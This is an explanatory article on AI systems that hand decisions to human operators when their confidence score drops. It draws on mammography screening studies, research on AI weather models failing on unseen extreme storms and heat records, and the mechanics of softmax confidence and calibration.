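# Handing control from AI to human operators when model confidence drops, and the problem of events outside the training data

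## What a confidence-triggered handover is

In a confidence-triggered handover, an AI system works alone until its confidence score, a number it computes for how likely its output is to be right, drops below a set threshold. It then passes the decision, or physical control of a machine, to a person. Versions of this exist in cancer screening, automated driving and software agents, for much the same reason: the system can do most of the work, but few people would trust it with all of it, and there are not enough people to check everything.

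A "reject option" lets a learned model withhold an answer instead of answering every input, even those on which its answer would be worthless. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, cites work on the idea by Chow and by Hellman from 1970. More recently, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) analyses how the spread of a model's scores affects the best place to set a pair of thresholds.

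Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describe two better-known arrangements. A "human-in-the-loop" makes each decision on the machine's recommendation, while a "human-on-the-loop" oversees a machine that acts directly. In a confidence-triggered handover, the person may be doing neither when the system calls them in, so a great deal depends on the system calling at the right time.

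### Once round the loop

In breast-cancer screening, for example, a model might take four X-ray images as input, two of each breast, and produce an output ("normal" or "suspicious") and a confidence score. Confidence here is just a number, which systems compute in different ways, some much better than others. A program compares the score with the threshold. If the score is high enough, the output stands. If not, the images go to a radiologist, who reads them and decides, and the machine moves on to the next exam.

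In notation close to that of Hendrickx and colleagues, write x for the input, h(x) for the model's output, c(x) for its confidence score and τ for the threshold. The whole system m then behaves like this:

m(x) = h(x) if c(x) ≥ τ, and m(x) = ∅ if c(x) < τ

where ∅ stands for "no answer, ask a person". The share of inputs that get an answer without a person is the system's coverage. Anyone can make such a system look accurate by letting it answer only the easiest cases, at the price of very low coverage, so neither figure means much without the other.

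*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) shows most clearly why a confidence-triggered handover should outperform either the AI or the human alone. The study simulated the handover on past exams from the German screening programme, with one threshold for confident "normal" readings and another for confident "suspicious" ones. The radiologist read everything in between without seeing the software's assessment. On exams from two sites not used in training, the software alone was worse than the average radiologist. It found 84.6% of the cancers against the radiologist's 87.2%, and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women against 93.4%. The combination nevertheless found 2.6 percentage points more cancers than the radiologist alone and cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women, while the software correctly classified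 63% of exams as normal by itself. This is possible because a model that is mediocre overall can be very good on the cases where its confidence score is high, and the handover uses its readings only for those cases.

The result should be discounted somewhat. Vara, the company behind the software, paid for the study, and the radiologists' decisions came from old records. The data also included only cancers that screening had found at the time, so the study could not count a cancer that everybody had missed as an error.

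Low confidence is only one possible trigger. In the MASAI trial, a randomised trial of AI in mammography summarised in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software sent low- and intermediate-risk exams to one reader and high-risk exams to two. It sorted exams by risk, which differs from confidence because a model can be quite sure that an exam is high-risk. Kroll and Berzins suggest another trigger, a monitor that checks whether the assumptions behind a system's safety case still hold and puts people on alert when they do not.

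The handover process ends when control returns to the machine. With mammograms, this requires no decision because the next exam is a separate case. In a car, a person or system first has to judge that the cause of the handover has passed. A recovered confidence score may be weak evidence of that, since it comes from the same model whose confidence dropped.

### A case, a confirmation, or the wheel

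The person may receive a single case, a request for confirmation, or physical control of a moving machine. These differ mainly in how much time the person has to respond.

Passing on a single case is usually called deferral, and the scan is the standard example. In Germany's mammography screening programme, two radiologists read each exam independently. If either finds it suspicious, at least three radiologists discuss it in a consensus conference, and if they still find it suspicious, the woman comes back for further tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, found that radiologists using AI support spent a median of 30 seconds on exams that the software had left unclassified. Although the reading is quick, it is rarely urgent. An exam can wait in a worklist overnight or for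 days, and the images do not change in the meantime.

In a confirmation, by contrast, the system keeps control but needs a person's approval to go ahead. For example, when a lorry blocks a driverless car's lane, the software may plan a path round it, across a solid line, and send a remote operator the camera pictures and a request for approval. The operator answers yes or no, and the car does its own steering throughout, an arrangement known as remote assistance. A language-model agent that stops before deleting a folder and waits for its user's approval follows the same pattern. The system can usually wait for seconds or minutes, though waiting is harder for a car in traffic than for a program. However, the person judges the machine's plan from whatever data the machine sends, so a hazard that the software failed to detect may not appear in the request at all.

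When a car hands control to its driver, it issues a takeover request, such as a chime and a warning light. The driver must then look up, work out what is happening, and steer or brake. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres every second. The time budget, the interval between the request and the moment the driver must have control, is measured in seconds, and the driver starts with the speed, lane and following distance the software had set. If the driver does not react, the car needs an automatic fallback, such as braking to a stop.

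Kroll and Berzins argue that a person's mere presence is weak evidence of safety. They would instead ask whether that person will notice that something is wrong, can override the machine, and can stop the unwanted effect before it happens. A radiologist reviewing a deferred scan is well placed to do all three, but a driver with a few seconds to react may not be.

### Events outside the record

The examples so far have been ordinary hard cases. Handovers matter most, or at least people most want them, when something happens that the model's training data didn't cover.

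A machine-learning model learns only from its training data. The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations from which those data came. Kroll and Berzins show why frequency matters with the example of a targeting system that engineers test on land in a temperate zone and a navy then uses at sea near deserts, where dust clouds, rare in the tests, may be common. An out-of-distribution input departs further from the training data, because it is of a kind that the training distribution did not contain at all. Hendrickx and colleagues list several sources of such inputs: no training set covers every imaginable situation, sensors break, attackers build inputs to mislead the model, and conditions change after the data are collected. Kroll and Berzins note that a classifier with n categories may at any time be given an object of kind n + 1. Unless its designers provided for "none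 of the above", it must assign the object to one of its n categories.

Hendrickx and colleagues therefore separate two grounds for deferral. One is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer even in familiar territory: healthy and diseased cases may look alike, or the model may be too simple for the pattern. The other is novelty, where the input is too unlike anything in the training data. A blurred shadow on a normal mammogram is ambiguous, while an image from a broken detector is novel. A confidence score that tracks ambiguity well need not track novelty, and the success of the mammography simulation is mostly evidence about ambiguity. (Its two outside sites were new to the model, but they still supplied mammograms from the same national programme.)

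Most out-of-distribution inputs do no harm. The harmful kind are popularly called "black swans", and *Prologue to The Black Swan* (Taleb, 2007) gives three criteria for them: the event lies outside regular expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility"; it has an extreme impact; and people afterwards construct explanations that make it look predictable. This last criterion, hindsight, bears on what engineers do after an accident. Taleb complains that people learn too precisely from disasters, as when France built a wall along the previous German invasion route and the German army went around it. Engineers who retrain a model on its latest accident may make the same mistake.

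Grey swans are a milder category with more than one definition. The *Glossary* of Taleb's book defines a "Mandelbrotian Gray Swan" as an event, such as an earthquake or a stock-market crash, that people can somewhat take into account but cannot calculate precisely. *Grey Swan Tropical Cyclones* (Lin and Emanuel, 2015) uses a definition that fits machine learning better, a high-impact storm that could not be predicted from history alone but may be foreseeable from physical knowledge together with historical data. Hurricane Katrina does not qualify under this definition because various studies had anticipated its effect on New Orleans. Typhoon Haiyan does not qualify either, because its water levels of up to 8 metres were close to the 7.3 metres of an 1897 typhoon in the same area.

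A cyclone in the Persian Gulf does qualify. Nobody has recorded one there, but Lin and Emanuel simulated 3,100 surge events for Dubai, using a model that generates storms from the physics of the atmosphere and ocean instead of extrapolating from past storms. The worst produced a surge of 7.4 metres. Such extremes have return periods of roughly 30,000 to 200,000 years, but they are physically possible. For Cairns in Australia, the same method put the thousand-year surge at about 3.5 metres, compared with about 2.3 metres in an earlier study that extended the historical storm record. A model that learns only from the historical record can underestimate danger in the same way.

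Designers can prepare for a grey swan, unlike a black swan, by simulating it, writing a rule for it, or adding synthetic examples to the training data. In *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy*, Ricci and Sheng (2017) rate grey swans as moderately predictable from both theory and data. They rate black swans as the least predictable from either, with no warnings.

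Whether an event is a black swan also depends on the observer. In a footnote to a later edition of his prologue, under the heading *On the Plumage of Birds*, Taleb calls it a severe mistake to look for an "objective Black Swan", because the attacks of September 11, 2001 were one for the victims but not for the perpetrators. An event can likewise be a black swan for a model but not for its operator. Kroll and Berzins mention an image-recognition system that is shown an adversary's new weapon and cannot recognise it even as new. An analyst who read about the weapon last week would recognise it. A handover helps most when, as here, the event is unfamiliar to the model but familiar to the person. If it is new to both, as a cyclone would be to a forecaster in Dubai who had only local records, the person brings general knowledge and caution but no experience of that kind of event.

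### Four outcomes

Each time round the loop, the score is either above or below the threshold, and the model's output is either right or wrong.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Score above threshold** | The system acts correctly and nobody has to do anything | Silent failure: the system acts on its error and sends no request |
| **Score below threshold** | Needless request: a person spends time on a case the machine had right | Useful request: a person has the chance to correct the error |

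Hendrickx and colleagues report a quality measure that adds two cells of this table, the probability that the system keeps a right answer (top left) and the probability that it rejects a wrong one (bottom right). The other two cells are different kinds of mistake. A needless request takes somebody's time, but that person can see that it happened, whereas a silent failure goes unnoticed unless someone checks work that the machine has marked as safe.

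German screening provides rare data on that cell because radiologists also read the exams that the software tagged as normal. In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites, the software tagged 262,055 exams as normal, and radiologists found 45 cancers among them, about one in 5,800. The true number may be higher, since this count includes only cancers that a radiologist spotted. Screening found 20 cancers among the 154,891 tagged exams where at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, and 25 among the 107,164 where neither did, nearly twice the rate. The tag may have made readers less careful, but this is weak evidence because the numbers are small and the radiologists chose when to use the software.

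For everyday screening, one in 5,800 looks like a good trade-off. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the tagged exams, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with ordinary double reading, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists checked them.

That calculation is about frequent events, however, and an average can hide failures on rare ones. Kroll and Berzins describe a model that identifies aircraft parts and gets every helicopter part wrong. Its overall accuracy can still be excellent, because most of its inputs are parts of fixed-wing aircraft. Similarly, a system can do very well on the combined measure even if its few silent failures include the worst events it will ever encounter.

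Unprecedented events can fall into any of the four cells. A model sometimes gets an unfamiliar input right, with or without a high score. If it gets the input wrong and the score drops, the event falls in the bottom right cell and the handover works as its designers intended. If it gets the input wrong and the score stays high, the event falls in the top right cell, and nobody learns of the error until it has caused harm.

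Ordinary testing cannot settle the matter because, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out, it relies on test data that represent the system's working environment, including inputs it should reject. Engineers can simulate such inputs for a grey swan but have nothing to simulate for a black swan, and Kroll and Berzins warn that simulated cases may not be distributed like real ones. Even in the bottom-right cell, the system is only certain to send a request. The person who receives it still has to find a better answer than the machine's in the time left.

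## Why learned models fail on events they have not seen

Developers usually train a model by adjusting its parameters until its average error on the training data is as small as they can make it. Suppose that events of kind k make up a share f_k of the data, and that the model's average error on them is L_k. Training then reduces the sum

L = Σ f_k L_k

in which a rare event counts for very little, however much harm it does. If one example in 100,000 is of a certain kind, and the model's errors on it are 100 times the usual size, getting rid of those errors would lower the average by only about 0.1%. A small improvement on everyday cases would achieve as much. For an event that is absent from the data, f_k is zero, and the sum comes out the same whether the model would handle that event well or disastrously.

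Developers can give rare events more influence in training by multiplying the model's errors on them by a large weight, but this doesn't help with events absent from the training data, which produce no errors to multiply. The model's response to such an event comes from what it learned from other events. That response is sometimes good enough, and much of the recent research on AI forecasts of extreme weather is in effect a debate about when.

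### What an empty record can rule out

An event may be missing from the data because it is impossible, or just because the record is short. A result known as the rule of three limits how common it could be. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of a record without a single one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n trials without the event, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n.

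The main experiment below used weather data from 1979 to 2015. For an event that never happened in those 37 years, the upper bound on its yearly probability is 3/37, or about 8%. An event that happens about once every 12 years could therefore be missing from the whole record. Lowering the bound to once in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years of records without the event. The calculation also assumes the probability stays the same each year, which is doubtful in a warming climate.

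The rule of three applies to an event that somebody has already named. A different method estimates the total probability of all the kinds of event that have not turned up yet, which statisticians call the missing mass. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If N observations include N₁ kinds that occurred exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is

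N₁ / N

Suppose the operator of a delivery robot logs 10,000 unplanned stops and sorts them by cause, and 50 causes appear only once. The estimated chance that the next stop has a cause not yet in the log is then 50/10,000, or one in 200. The reasoning is that if one stop were removed from the log at random, its cause would be new to the remaining 9,999 only if it had appeared once. The chance of picking such a stop is 50 in 10,000.

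The estimate depends on how finely the operator sorts the causes, and it assumes that future stops will come from the same distribution as past ones. It also doesn't predict what the new causes will be or how much damage they will do. For example, the one stop in 200 with a new cause might involve an unfamiliar kind of doormat.

### Inside and outside the training data

A model interpolates when a new input lies among its training examples and extrapolates when the input lies beyond them. If temperature is the only input, a model trained on days from 0 to 35 °C interpolates for a day at 20 °C and extrapolates for a day at 40 °C.

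The boundary of the training data is harder to draw when there are thousands of variables. One candidate is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the training points. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, cite an argument that new inputs in high dimensions very probably fall outside the hull, which makes it a poor way to identify unusual inputs. They use a stricter and simpler test that counts an input as extrapolation if at least one variable lies outside its range in training.

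Weather is an unusually good subject for testing how learned models handle events they have not seen. Researchers have decades of global data, can check forecasts within days, and can compare learned models with physics-based ones, which calculate the movement of the atmosphere from equations.

### An experiment with missing storms

An AI weather model such as Nvidia's FourCastNet takes in the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to several days. The model learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. FourCastNet itself contains no physics equations.

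Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, created an artificial grey swan by removing strong storms from these data. Meteorologists rank tropical cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5, and the lower the air pressure at the centre, the stronger the storm. The researchers deleted the moments at which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. They then tested the retrained model on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, their approximation of Category 5. (ERA5 understates the strength of real storms, so these limits apply only within that data set.)

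A model might do worse simply because it had less data, so the researchers also trained a version on an equally small set that kept every strong storm. Two more versions were each trained without the strong storms from just one ocean. The researchers trained five copies of each version from different random starting points, making 25 models. Each model took about a week to train on four high-end graphics processors.

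| What the researchers removed from training | Forecasts of the Category 5 test storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Storms intensify roughly as observed, though somewhat too weakly |
| A random quarter, but no strong storms | About as good as with all the data |
| Strong storms everywhere | Storms stall near 980 hPa, or weaken |
| Strong storms in the Western Pacific | Pacific storms intensify, less accurately than with all the data |
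| Strong storms in the North Atlantic | Atlantic storms intensify, less accurately than with all the data |

Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023, is an example of this failure. The researchers made 255 forecasts with each version of the model by running each of its five copies from 51 slightly different starting conditions. When the training data included strong storms, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost every forecast, although about a day late. When the training data did not include them, every forecast had Lee weaken at first and then recover very slowly, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

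The other storms followed the same pattern. If a forecast began before the storm had reached 988 hPa, the version trained without strong storms intensified it for about a day, and then the storm almost stopped strengthening, close to the lowest tropical pressure in the training data. If the storm was already stronger than 988 hPa when the forecast began, the model weakened it towards the values in its training data. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

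Ordinary testing based on average scores would have given a developer no reason to prefer one version to another. The version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, and Category 1 and 2 storms. It even predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about equally well.

The forecasts also gave no sign of being wrong. In a plain-language account of the work, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues write that the model reverts to what it has learned "to confidently predict mild conditions when a catastrophe is approaching". FourCastNet does not compute a confidence score. Disagreement among several forecasts is a common substitute, but every forecast of Lee showed the storm weakening at first.

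The model's training data contained plenty of examples of such low pressures, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones run on heat released by condensing water. In the tropics, very low pressure goes with very strong wind, while at higher latitudes the link is much looser. The training data lacked examples of the variables combining and behaving as they do in a tropical cyclone, and familiar values of each variable separately did not make up for that.

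Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts against gradient-wind balance, which relates the winds around a cyclone to its pressure. Within about 200 km of the storm's centre, the forecasts violated this balance, even in the version of the model that had all the data and predicted strong storms well. Building the balance into the model therefore might not have fixed the version that failed.

The experiment tested only one model, now an old one, because retraining newer models from scratch costs too much. It also left a wide gap, from Category 2 to Category 5, so it does not show what happens when an event only slightly exceeds the training data. The researchers expect other models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way, but others would have to test this.

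### Help from other places

The two versions trained without strong storms from one ocean did much better than the version trained without any. Trained without the strong storms of the Western Pacific, which accounted for about half of those removed, FourCastNet still predicted that all the Pacific test storms would intensify. In 3 of 13 cases, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data. This surprised the researchers, because the inputs contain implicit information about location, and a model could have learned that strong storms happen only in the Atlantic.

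The Dubai floods of April 2024 were a natural test of the same ability. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) averaged the rainfall over a 100 km by 100 km square around the city. This average peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the maximum in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two leading AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 mm.

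A model could have managed this either by extrapolating from weaker storms near Dubai or by using what it learned from equally heavy rain elsewhere, which the researchers call "translocation". They therefore distinguish a regional grey swan, for which similar events of at least the same strength exist elsewhere in the training data, from a global grey swan, for which none exist anywhere in the data. The Dubai storm was regional by this definition, because similar weather systems had produced up to 126 mm in 12 hours elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere.

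Researchers trained GraphCast further on data that left rainfall around Dubai unchanged but capped it at 30 mm per 12 hours wherever else storms like Dubai's 2024 storm had occurred. The model still predicted the 2024 storm's winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm. GraphCast's original forecast had evidently relied on storms in other places.

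This is good evidence that the model carries rainfall information from one region to another. It is weaker evidence that the model cannot extrapolate, because capping the rain elsewhere both removes examples and trains the model to predict that such storms never bring more than 30 mm. The model could apply that false pattern to Dubai, just as it applied the true one. Training from scratch without the heavier storms would have been a cleaner experiment, but it was too expensive.

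Learned models can also underpredict events within the range of their training data. For the five strongest comparable storms of 2020 to 2023, which brought 90 mm or more in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at between 30 and 60 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this to the rarity of such storms and part to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. Smoothing a fine detail such as an intense band of rain lowers its peak. FuXi's poor forecast for Dubai seems to have been largely due to smoothing, because one day ahead, when less smoothing had accumulated, it predicted 44 mm.

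### A soft cap on records

Case studies cannot show how common such failures are, so Zhang and colleagues collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a point on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that point and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They then compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

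Across all days, the AI models mostly outperformed HRES. On record-breaking days, HRES outperformed every AI model for heat, cold and wind at almost all forecast ranges. The gap was widest in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for hot records and too high for cold records, and they predicted too few records overall.

The more a record exceeded the old maximum, the larger the AI models' errors were, and the increase was almost linear. A ceiling on the forecasts would produce this pattern. If a forecast could never rise above an old record of 38 °C, it would be at least 1 °C too low on a 39 °C day and at least 4 °C too low on a 42 °C day. Zhang and colleagues write that the models behave as if they had an implicit "(soft) cap". HRES also underestimated temperatures during large heat records, but by much less.

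Many of the 162,751 records are not independent, because neighbouring points are often part of the same heatwave. The full set might come from a modest number of weather events. The pattern still held in different climate zones and seasons, and again in 2018. It also fits the storm experiment, where forecasts stalled near the edge of the training range.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) soon replied to *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* with *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They argue that much of the apparent weakness of AI models came from comparing two different kinds of forecast.

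A deterministic forecast gives a single value, such as 36 °C in London tomorrow. A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possibilities, usually as an ensemble of about 50 separate forecasts. If 10 of the 50 exceed 40 °C, the forecast probability of exceeding 40 °C is 20%.

Developers commonly train deterministic AI models to minimise squared error, which is lowest on average when the model predicts the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow has an 80% chance of 34 °C and a 20% chance of 42 °C. The mean is 35.6 °C, which will not happen in either case. If the local record is 40 °C, the mean forecast does not show the 20% chance of breaking it. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it will show either 34 °C or 42 °C. Wessel and colleagues say that researchers should not compare the two as if they were the same kind of forecast.

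A related problem, the forecaster's dilemma, arises when researchers judge forecasts only on days when something extreme happened. This rewards exaggeration because it leaves out false alarms. Somebody who predicted record heat every morning would look very accurate on the days when it occurred.

Zhang and colleagues checked for the forecaster's dilemma. When they counted false alarms as well as misses, HRES still did better. It also did better when they selected cases by forecast instead of by outcome, using those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast predicted a record, although this set of cases was much smaller. The dilemma alone therefore does not explain their result.

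The difference between a mean and a single run clearly explains some of the missing records, since a mean reaches extreme values less often than the weather does. It is less convincing as an explanation of why the AI models fell further short when a record did occur. In the example above, the mean forecast is always 6.4 degrees too low on days that reach 42 °C. A single run with no better information would be exactly right on one such day in five and 8 degrees too low on the other four, so it would also be 6.4 degrees too low on average. To do better on average, a single run would have to be too hot in general or contain extra information about which days will be hot. Some of the advantage of HRES over the older AI models may therefore have been real.

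In the stronger part of their reply, Wessel and colleagues tested two probabilistic AI models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. They scored the forecasts over all days with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). For record-breaking heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's score by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%.

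The AI ensembles were also less likely to miss a record entirely. Depending on the forecast range, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were also well calibrated. Records occurred about as often as it predicted, but about 1.5 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted.

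A simple statistical correction based on past errors removed part of the physical ensemble's disadvantage. The corrected ensemble completely missed between 9% and 16% of records, as few as the AI models did, but the AI models still had clearly better Brier scores.

The ranking depends partly on which data count as the truth. ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Against the operational analysis, which the AI models' developers had used for fine-tuning, those models won clearly. Against ERA5, the results were mixed. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations again favoured the AI models, by 10% for WeatherNext 2 three days ahead. However, half of the station records were still hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one. (A station can be hotter than the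 average of the grid cell around it, so some of these misses say little about the forecast.)

The reply covers only one variable in one year, but it refutes any general claim that AI models forecast record heat worse than physics-based ones. It does not show that AI models can extrapolate, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. A local heat record is usually a regional grey swan at most. Hamburg's hottest June day on record would be unremarkable in Baghdad, and both cities are in the training data. Forecasting a Category 5 cyclone was a much harder test for the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms, because its training data contained nothing similar from any region.

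### Better tracks, weaker winds

Tropical cyclones are a harder test than heat because their strongest winds occupy a small area and change quickly. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three probabilistic AI models on 178 cyclones. In the 2025 season, the best model, FGN (which underlies WeatherNext 2), predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms the researchers could compare.

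FGN and GenCast, the model behind WeatherGen, both tended to forecast peak winds that were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference. The AI ensembles also had calibration errors, so the spread of their forecasts was an unreliable guide to how wrong they might be. A system that uses this spread to decide when to hand control to a person would inherit those errors.

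The training data help explain why models predict a cyclone's position better than its strength. Sun and colleagues point out that large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and that such winds are not rare. The extreme part of the storm is its core. A model that correctly predicts a cyclone's path is therefore relying mostly on conditions similar to those in its training data.

Chalumeau and colleagues found that lower pressure went with stronger wind almost as consistently in the forecasts as in the reference data, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN against −0.88. So the models had learned roughly how the two vary together, even though their storms were too weak. Although the developers had fine-tuned the models on sharper data, the peak winds remained close to those of ERA5, which are also too weak. This suggests that some of the error came from the training data rather than from a failure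 to generalise. However, the study looked only at storms that happened, so it could not measure false alarms, and none of its models had been trained without strong storms.

### What extra data can repair

If weak winds come from poor data, better data should help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model that learned from two datasets at once. The first was about 20 terabytes of global weather data. The second was an expert-curated table of only about 10 megabytes, which gave the positions, wind speeds and dimensions of nearly 5,000 historical cyclones.

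The small table greatly improved forecasts of intensity, the weak point of earlier AI models. The new model predicted maximum wind speed more accurately than HAFS, a specialised US hurricane model that simulates storms in fine detail, with significant gains from half a day to just over three days ahead. Its five-day forecasts of storm position were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It also better predicted rapid intensification, when maximum wind speed rises by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. The best score for these predictions, calculated as correct predictions divided by the sum of correct predictions, false alarms and misses, rose from just under 0.3 to 0.5.

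Most of the paper's authors work for the company that built the model, but forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center took part in the evaluation and used the model's forecasts during the 2025 season. Physics-based models are still useful. Adding WeatherNext Cyclones to the Center's usual blend of intensity models improved it by about 6% on average, but at long range the existing blend was more accurate than WeatherNext Cyclones alone.

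Alet and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extremes. That conclusion is fair for kinds of extremes that have happened before. Their table of historical storms includes real Category 5 cyclones, which Sun and colleagues removed from FourCastNet's training data. The table helps with scarce examples and blurred measurements, but no such table contains a true grey swan.

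Training examples of grey swans have to be generated artificially. Sun and colleagues doubt that generative AI can do this alone, because nobody has yet shown that it can produce physically realistic extremes beyond its own training data. They consider physics-based simulation more promising, though it is still unclear how to insert an artificial storm into a realistic global atmosphere without making conditions elsewhere unrealistic. Another option is to run a physical model many times and repeatedly restart it from the runs heading towards an extreme, using a fast AI model to help choose them.

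Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a more direct method in *Gray Swan Factory*. They looked for small changes to the initial weather that would turn Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022, into something like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. They specified a place, a time and a target intensity. A program then ran the forecast, calculated how each change in the starting conditions would move the result towards the target, adjusted those conditions slightly and repeated the process 1,000 times. A penalty kept the changes small.

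The altered Fiona turned sharply west and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, far below Sandy's 940 hPa. The model was too coarse to represent a hurricane's core, and the effect of this is unknown. But a finer version started from the same conditions also produced a storm stronger than Sandy, at 929 hPa.

The method shows that a storm is plausible but gives no probability for it. When Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 random changes of similar size, none produced anything close to the designed storm. The missing probability is a problem for planning and also for training, because developers have no historical frequency from which to work out how many artificial disasters to add. If they add too many, a model may predict disasters that do not come, and if they add too few, the disasters will again have almost no weight in the average.

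Hakim and Agrawal could specify a target because Sandy had already happened, and FourCastNet's training data lacked certain storms only because researchers had removed them. No one can specify such a target for a black swan. Outside weather forecasting, there may also be no reliable equations for generating an example, as with an unfamiliar object on a road. Adding many synthetic extremes can bring many grey swans into the training data, but the probability of an event outside that data (the missing mass) does not fall to zero.

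## How confidence is measured, and why it can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

A confidence-triggered handover can help with an unfamiliar event only if the event lowers the confidence score. Most classifiers compute this score while choosing an answer, and engineers have several ways to correct or replace it. The resulting scores are often reliable on inputs like the training data, but they can stay high on unfamiliar ones. For one common family of models, there is a proof that the score must stay high on inputs far enough from the training data.

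### Softmax probability

The last layer of a classifier gives each possible class a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K of K classes into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. The usual confidence score is the largest of these probabilities. If a mammography model gives "normal" a logit of 2 and "suspicious" a logit of 1, its confidence in "normal" is e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73.

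Only the differences between logits matter here, so logits of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. The score therefore compares the classes with one another and does not measure how well the input fits any of them. Even a photograph of a cat would get probabilities for "normal" and "suspicious" that add up to 1.

### Calibration and temperature scaling

Nothing in the softmax formula guarantees that a model is right 73% of the time when its score is 0.73. The most popular measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE), one of several that Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, used to compare methods. It sorts N outputs into buckets by confidence score and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

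ECE = Σ (n_s / N) × |accuracy in bucket s − average confidence in bucket s|

where n_s is the number of outputs in bucket s. Suppose a model gives 60 outputs an average confidence of 95% and gets 54 of them right (90%), and gives another 40 an average of 70% and gets 30 right (75%). It is overconfident in one bucket and underconfident in the other, both by 5 points, so its ECE is 0.05.

Besides a low ECE, a handover requires confidence scores that are lower on the cases the model gets wrong. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model that returns the overall frequency of each class for every input is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give users no information about individual inputs. If 6 women in 1,000 had cancer, a program could mark every exam "normal, 99.4%" and be calibrated, but it could not identify which exams a radiologist should check.

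Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct miscalibrated confidence scores. Engineers divide every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax, and choose the T that best fits labelled examples kept out of training. With T = 2, logits of 2 and 1 become 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in the top class falls from 0.73 to 0.62.

Temperature scaling makes confidence better match accuracy on familiar data, but it adds no information about the input. It never changes which class has the highest score. With two classes, it also doesn't change which inputs have the lowest confidence, so a system that hands its least confident 10% of cases to an operator would hand over the same cases before and after scaling.

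### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

The two grounds for deferral in Hendrickx and colleagues' survey, ambiguity and novelty, correspond roughly to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but not aleatoric uncertainty such as that caused by a blurred shadow on a mammogram.

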